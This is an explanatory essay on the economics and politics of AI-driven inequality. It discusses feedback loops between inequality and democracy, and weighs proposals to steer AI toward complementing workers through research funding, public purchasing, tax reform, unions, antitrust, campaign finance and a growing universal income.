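A loop matters because it multiplies whatever AI does at the start. Take an invented example in which AI raises inequality by 10 points on some scale, and each extra point returns half a point through politics, perhaps because the wealthy win a tax cut. The first 10 points bring 5 more, those bring 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If *s* is the initial shock and *r* is the number of points that each point returns, the total is

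$$\text{total rise} = \frac{s}{1-r}$$

as long as *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.1 the loop hardly matters, since 10 points become about 11. With *r* at 0.9 they become 100. If *r* is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points and inequality never settles, and if *r* is higher, each round is larger than the one before.

*r* is the product of two effects: how much a point of inequality weakens democracy, and how much inequality that weakening adds. If either is close to zero, there is almost no loop. The evidence on the second effect is much poorer than on the first, so nobody can say with any confidence whether *r* is nearer to 0.1 or 0.9.

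With *r* fixed at 0.5, inequality would drift back down if AI stopped raising it. For inequality to stay high by itself, as in Bell and Korinek's "new equilibrium", politics has to work differently once inequality passes some threshold. Suppose that below 15 extra points, half of the extra inequality disappears by the next election, because voters can still punish governments that tolerate it. Above 15, the wealthy control the main parties, and the extra inequality grows by a fifth from one election to the next until it reaches a ceiling of 40. A single shock of 10 points then fades to 5 and 2.5, while a single shock of 20 grows to 24, then to about 29 and 35, and settles at 40.

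In this example, two shocks of 10 do no lasting damage if two elections separate them, because the first has shrunk to 2.5 points by the time the second arrives. This is why Bell and Korinek stress a sudden displacement of workers. A change that would do no lasting damage over twenty years could do permanent damage if it happened in two. The threshold is invented, and there is little evidence on whether real democracies have one.

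### Growth and elections as a brake

Two years before the essay, Boix wrote that advanced democracies would probably survive AI because he expected them to become richer, and democracy has been very stable in rich countries. Of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half occurred in countries with an income per person below $2,500, and none in countries above $10,000. One explanation is that higher taxes hurt wealthy people less as they get richer, so they have less reason to resist democracy. Boix also expected what he calls "re-equilibration", in which elections force governments to respond, for example with education, new regulation or limits on the technology.

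Boix counted only complete collapses into dictatorship when he studied how income affects democratic survival. Rau and Stokes studied gradual erosion and found that national wealth gave only weak and inconsistent protection, and that a democracy's age gave none. A rich democracy can therefore be safe from a coup and still deteriorate. Boix himself expects AI to have worrying effects on the quality of democracy.

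Boix also says re-equilibration requires that the shock not be "too abrupt or large" and that politicians remain accountable to the public rather than to AI's owners. Bell and Korinek fear the opposite case, in which AI suddenly displaces many workers and elites gain influence over policy, so the disagreement is largely about how likely that is. Boix thinks wealthy people will tolerate democracy more easily if their assets are digital and can leave the country, but assets that can leave are also hard to tax, and a government would reduce inequality by taxing them.

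Voters might still insist on redistribution. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* cites some research in which workers harmed by new technology became more supportive of redistribution, and other research in which they moved toward the populist right. Italo Colantone, who co-wrote the robot studies, told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, so they at least produce resources that governments could redistribute. Import competition, by contrast, ruined whole industrial districts. But the people in Borwein and colleagues' survey who expected AI to replace workers especially favored taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration, and only some of these policies would narrow the income gap.

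Boix is more pessimistic about poorer countries. If robots make cheap labor unnecessary, companies may move factories back to rich countries, and the countries they leave will have less money to compensate anyone.

### Similar arguments from other authors

Boix wrote before Bell and Korinek's essay existed, and Carvalho's reference list includes neither of them, so both appear to have reached their views separately. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* is more cautious, concluding that AI's effects on labor and capital "may strain democracy" unless governments gradually adopt new policies. Its abstract doesn't show whether it builds on Bell and Korinek. Jackson and Woolley do build on them, and in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* they warn of concentrated wealth and power "preserving only the façade of democracy". Elections would continue but decide little, as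 they might in Bell and Korinek's new equilibrium.

The agreement between Boix and Carvalho is some evidence for their view, since they started from different assumptions about how far AI will advance. But it is not quite independent evidence, because both rely on the same earlier work by Bartels for the claim that American politicians listen mainly to the rich.

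## Steering AI toward complementing workers, and the other proposals

The first remedy Bell and Korinek list is steering AI toward complementing workers, which applies before AI has changed anyone's income. In the Brookings summary, they say governments can do this by changing the rules for public research funding, and companies can do it by making human-centered AI part of their technology strategy.

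Federal research funding is probably a weak way to steer AI toward complementing workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, put federal spending on AI research at close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, and they think this is enough to make a difference. But they also report that industry hired nearly 70 percent of American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004, which means much of the important work happens where grant rules don't apply.

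Government purchasing looks more promising. Public insurance programs pay 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spend on health care, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to promote electronic health records, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. A similar program could favor AI that helps nurses and teachers over AI that replaces them.

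Steering AI through companies depends largely on their goodwill. The Partnership on AI guidelines that Bell co-led could help a well-meaning firm notice a problem before it installs a system. But firms don't have to use them, and a firm that does can still dismiss its staff.

### What makes an innovation good for workers

The theory behind steering comes from Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), which identifies three things that make an innovation desirable for workers: how well it complements labor, how poor the affected workers are, and labor's share of the cost of the goods involved. Workers' income matters because an extra dollar is worth more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. Korinek's plain-language account, INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, adds the size of the market and how much demand grows when prices fall.

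Augmentation can lower pay if demand doesn't rise enough. Navigation software and ride-hailing apps made it much easier to work as a driver. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 170 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. The newcomers presumably preferred driving to their other options, but existing drivers faced far more competition.

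In an earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) find that if the economy needs capital and labor together, which they consider the more realistic case, a planner who wants to raise wages should make capital more productive, not labor. For example, a restaurant with too few ovens gains more from better ovens than from faster cooks, and better ovens make its cooks more valuable. So a policy of funding whatever "augments workers" could fund the wrong technologies.

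Steering makes sense only because redistribution is costly or doesn't happen. If a government could move money between people at no cost, it should let firms use whichever technology produces the most and then share out the proceeds. For the same reason, Korinek and Stiglitz find in the 2026 version that steering is worth more where safety nets work badly.

The 2021 draft has a simple model of this trade-off. If machines do a fraction *A* of all tasks and people do the rest, output is

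$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{A}\right)^{A}\left(\frac{L}{1-A}\right)^{1-A}$$

and workers receive the fraction 1 − *A* of it. Take an economy with 50 units each of capital *K* and labor *L*. Output is highest when machines do half the tasks, and holding automation below that level gives these results:

| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 40% | 98 | 59 |
| 30% | 92 | 64 |
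| 20% | 82 | 66 |
| 10% | 69 | 62 |

Workers gain 9 units from the first reduction in automation, while the economy loses only 2 because the last few tasks that firms automate save them very little. Each further reduction helps workers less and lowers output more, and at 10 percent automation even workers would be better off with more machines.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) also find that as technology devalues labor, steering becomes more valuable at first, then less valuable beyond a critical threshold, after which the best policy relies more on redistribution. The likely reason is that early on, workers have more to lose and still produce a good deal, so protecting demand for their labor is worthwhile. Once machines can do nearly everything for less than a person needs to live on, keeping people in jobs sacrifices a lot of output to support a very small wage. Steering should then aim more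 at human well-being than at making workers productive.

Redistribution may also become easier to afford. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a tax on workers whom AI helps, set just high enough to keep the pay of workers whom AI can replace at its old level. As AI becomes more productive, the necessary tax rate rises and then falls, because the gains eventually outgrow the losses.

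How long steering stays useful therefore depends on how fast AI improves, and supporters of steering disagree about that speed. Acemoglu expects AI to be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years, according to Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of one of his articles. An April 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, places him among "the patient" and Korinek among "the alarmed". For Acemoglu, steering could shape work for decades, while Korinek sees it partly as a way to give governments time to prepare for an economy that needs much less labor.

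### What steering might gain and cost

The illustrative calculation below uses the equations in Korinek and colleagues' scenario model to estimate roughly how much steering AI could matter. They did not run it themselves. It keeps the extreme scenario's assumptions that firms use AI for 30 percent of all tasks and that AI cuts the cost of those tasks by more than half. But it lowers the share of those tasks that AI automates from 90 to 50 percent, and adds one new task for every two automated. It also leaves out unemployment, so its results differ a little from the full scenario's.

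Before AI, capital receives 40 percent of income. With AI, its share is

$$\text{capital share} = \left[0.4 + 0.6\,\psi\,m\,d\,(0.67-\rho)\right] \times q$$

As before, *md* is the share of tasks done with AI, *ψ* is the part automated and *ρ* is the number of new tasks per task automated. The 0.67 is there because buyers spend a third less on an automated task than before, and *q* measures how much the scarcity of capital adds to its owners' share. With mostly automation, the bracket comes to 0.509 and *q* to 1.09, which gives capital 55 percent. With steering, the bracket comes to 0.415 and *q* to 1.04, which gives capital 43 percent.

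| | Mostly automation | Steered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Part automated (*ψ*) | 90% | 50% |
| New tasks per task automated (*ρ*) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labor share | 45% | 57% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +6.5% | +17.5% |
| Output per worker, compared with no AI | +43% | +24% |
| Cognitive workers who must change occupation | 24% | 9% |

Workers do better with steering, and far fewer of them have to leave their occupation, but the loss of output is large. If output per worker is 100 without AI, workers get 64 and owners 79 with mostly automation. With steering, workers get 71 and owners 53, so workers gain 7 while total output falls by about 19. Automating and then taxing the owners to pay the workers would leave both groups better off than steering would, even if nearly three quarters of the money were wasted. On these numbers, the case for steering depends heavily on the fear that redistribution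 won't happen, or on benefits of work other than pay.

The wage gain from steering also depends on capital being scarce. If builders could add any amount of capital at the old price, the average wage would rise by 29 percent with mostly automation and by 24 percent with steering. In this model, steering leads to a higher average wage than mostly automation during the transition, but would lead to a lower one once investment caught up.

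In both columns, AI is assumed to save as much per task when it assists a worker as when it replaces one. If assistance saves less, steering costs more. Korinek and colleagues also treat the automated part as something that technology determines and firms take as given. The calculation shows what steering could achieve if policy could change that part, but critics doubt that it can.

### Whether anyone can pick the right AI

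The economist Joshua Gans makes this criticism most directly in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, a response to Acemoglu and colleagues. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types and conclude that only one, technology that creates new tasks, is clearly good for workers. They illustrate the difficulty with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One lets almost anybody do the job by following instructions, which would destroy the value of the mechanics' training. Another helps trained mechanics with harder diagnoses, but also lets beginners compete with veterans. A third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with hardly any workers to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues approve of the third without reservation, but admit that such tools may be rare.

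Gans objects that tools which spread expertise do what education does. Universal literacy ended the wage premium for being able to read, and nobody calls it bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can judge a tool's effects in advance, and an example from Acemoglu and colleagues supports him. They compare an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in intention. If so, a funding agency could approve a helpful tool and an employer could then turn it into something like Amazon's app.

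Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) offer two replies. Innovators may know who will gain and lose from their product even when officials don't. Governments could also promise to reward or tax an innovation later, once its effects are clear. The second reply is better because it doesn't rely on prediction, but it requires a government to measure how one tool affected wages, which is hard, and to keep its promise for years.

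The disagreement continued in October 2026, when Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter and Gans answered them. Gans (2026) collects the posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu wanted to confine AI systems to safe domains. Gans replied that this would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few, and that society should deal with the harms AI causes as they appear, as it does with the harms people cause. They were discussing AI agents that misbehave, not wages, but Gans's argument also applies to proposals for steering AI. It has some force against a ban on certain kinds of automation, but little against research grants or hospital purchasing, which leave firms free to build whatever else they like.

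Gans also wrote that a human always chooses the objective a machine-learning system pursues, so the people who build AI already impose their preferences on everyone else. This helps the case for steering, because a government that stays out leaves the choice to developers. Acemoglu argued that in a democracy, democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology this important. But a government wouldn't necessarily choose better than developers.

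### Whether firms and countries would go along

Gans reasonably asks why firms would choose the wrong AI. Markets produce too much pollution because polluters don't pay for the damage, but he doesn't see an equally clear market failure in firms' choice of AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues give at least one good reason to think firms sometimes automate too much. Suppose a firm pays a skilled worker $40 an hour who could earn $30 elsewhere. A machine that does the job for $35 an hour saves the firm $5, but society spends $35 on machinery to free up labor worth $30, so it is $5 poorer. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, and that this hurts workers' earnings. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) similarly show that a firm may simplify jobs to make workers easier to replace, even when this makes production less efficient. These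 arguments justify steering some automation, but they don't show that most AI is a mistake.

A firm that passes up cheap automation can lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that discourages it could lose exports to a rival. Subsidies and purchasing partly avoid this problem because they pay firms to build different tools. Health care and schools are also sensible places to start because patients and pupils mostly use local services. Owners would still have a strong reason to resist any larger effort, since steering costs them a third of their income in the illustration above.

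### Taxes on hiring and automating

Bell and Korinek want tax policy to stop putting hiring at a disadvantage. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimate, according to Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, that the United States has taxed labor at an effective rate of about 25 percent over the past 40 years. The rate on equipment, software and structures was around 15 percent in the 1990s and has been about 5 percent over the past 20 years. At those rates, a firm may replace a worker with a machine even if the machine is no cheaper before tax.

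US policy has since moved the other way. The 2025 tax law restored 100 percent expensing, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The agency also finds that effective tax rates are lowest on intangible assets, followed by equipment. Bloomberg Law's *Companies Reap Tax Boon as Law's Boost for Investment Kicks In* (2025) reported that capital spending had grown faster since the law passed at companies including Meta and Boeing. This growth doesn't show that the law eliminated jobs, because Meta had reasons to build data centers anyway and new equipment can create work as well as replace it.

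Expensing isn't obviously unfair either, since firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them. Much of the gap between taxes on labor and capital comes from taxes on employment. Governments could close it by taxing capital more or, as Korinek and Stiglitz prefer, taxing labor less. A higher tax on capital would make capital scarcer, which lowers wages in the scenario model. A lower tax on labor avoids this but reduces revenue, which the government would have to offset with other taxes, borrowing or spending cuts.

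The design of a capital tax also affects whether it steers firms away from automation. Suppose a firm earns $100 if it automates and $90 if it doesn't. After a 30 percent tax on profits it earns $70 or $63, so it still automates. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves that a profit tax doesn't change the incentive to automate in a model where firms automate too much. It also shows that a basic income doesn't change that incentive, but a levy on each automated task does. A profit tax is still well suited to redistribution, because in that model it raises money without discouraging a productive technology.

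### Unions and antitrust

Bell and Korinek also propose more unionization, collective bargaining and co-determination, in which workers share in decisions about technology. They consider this especially important in white-collar fields. Workers often know which tools would help them, and a union can refuse tools designed mainly to weaken its members. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend on it less. A say over technology protects workers from this better than higher pay alone. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues judged that workers as a group still had no meaningful voice in how AI develops.

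Antitrust enforcement would limit how much of AI's gains a few suppliers can keep as profit. Acemoglu and colleagues add that dominant firms influence what other companies build, since start-ups make products to sell to those firms or to get acquired by them. Stricter merger control could make it easier for companies to pursue other ideas. It could also make automation cheaper and displace workers faster, so antitrust does more to spread AI's profits than to protect jobs. According to Huxiu's summary, Acemoglu's July 2026 article also recommends taxing digital advertising to help break up the monopolies.

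### Political reforms

The remaining reforms are meant to protect democracy even if inequality rises. Bell and Korinek want secure, accessible and transparent elections, public funding of campaigns, and limits on the "revolving door" between government and the industries it regulates. Public funding addresses their first channel most directly, because a candidate who can run without large donors has less reason to please them. It would not stop wealthy people from lobbying or paying for their own political advertising.

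Participatory budgeting lets citizens discuss and decide how to spend part of a public budget. It might reduce discontent by giving people a real decision to make. But the sums would have to be large to affect inequality, and the process gives citizens no say over how the government taxes AI profits.

Bell and Korinek also suggest building AI systems that make public debate less polarized, which could help broad coalitions pass the other reforms. The proposal depends on AI companies to build these systems, even though their owners might lose from the reforms. People would also need to trust that the systems weren't favoring one side of a debate.

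### Income without work

Bell and Korinek warn against work requirements for social services because AI may eventually create technological unemployment, and when there are no jobs to find, such requirements only punish people.

Korinek's INET article proposes a "Seed Universal Income", a payment to everyone that grows automatically with income from sources other than labor. The payment could start very small and stay small if AI had modest effects, but it would rise if owners' income soared. The article also mentions public ownership of stakes in AI companies. For the nearer future, Carnegie recommends better data and trials of wage insurance, which typically covers part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. This insurance would help an office worker who has to start again in another field, even if mass unemployment never came.

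### Whether a weakened democracy could enact them

If Bell and Korinek are right about the feedback loop, their reforms will become harder to pass as the need for them grows. Fortune (2026) reported that Stiglitz also fears AI will worsen both political and economic inequality. The 2025 tax law is only weak evidence that this has already happened, because it largely extended or restored provisions from 2017, before the current AI boom.

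Some of the proposals need less political strength than others. Companies can change their strategy, unions can negotiate over technology, and agencies can often revise their own grant rules without a new law. Tax reform and public campaign funding, however, need a legislature willing to go against wealthy donors. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) prefer good jobs to transfers partly because it may be politically difficult to sustain large payments to people who can no longer earn a living.

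But under their 2026 result, this advantage is temporary. Past the threshold, the best policy shifts from steering to redistribution, when labor has lost much of its value and a strike no longer threatens anyone. Workers would then depend on the generosity of a government with less reason to listen to them. This makes a payment that starts small and grows by a fixed rule attractive, because voters could adopt it while they still have influence. A later government could repeal it, but taking a payment away from every citizen is usually harder than never introducing one.
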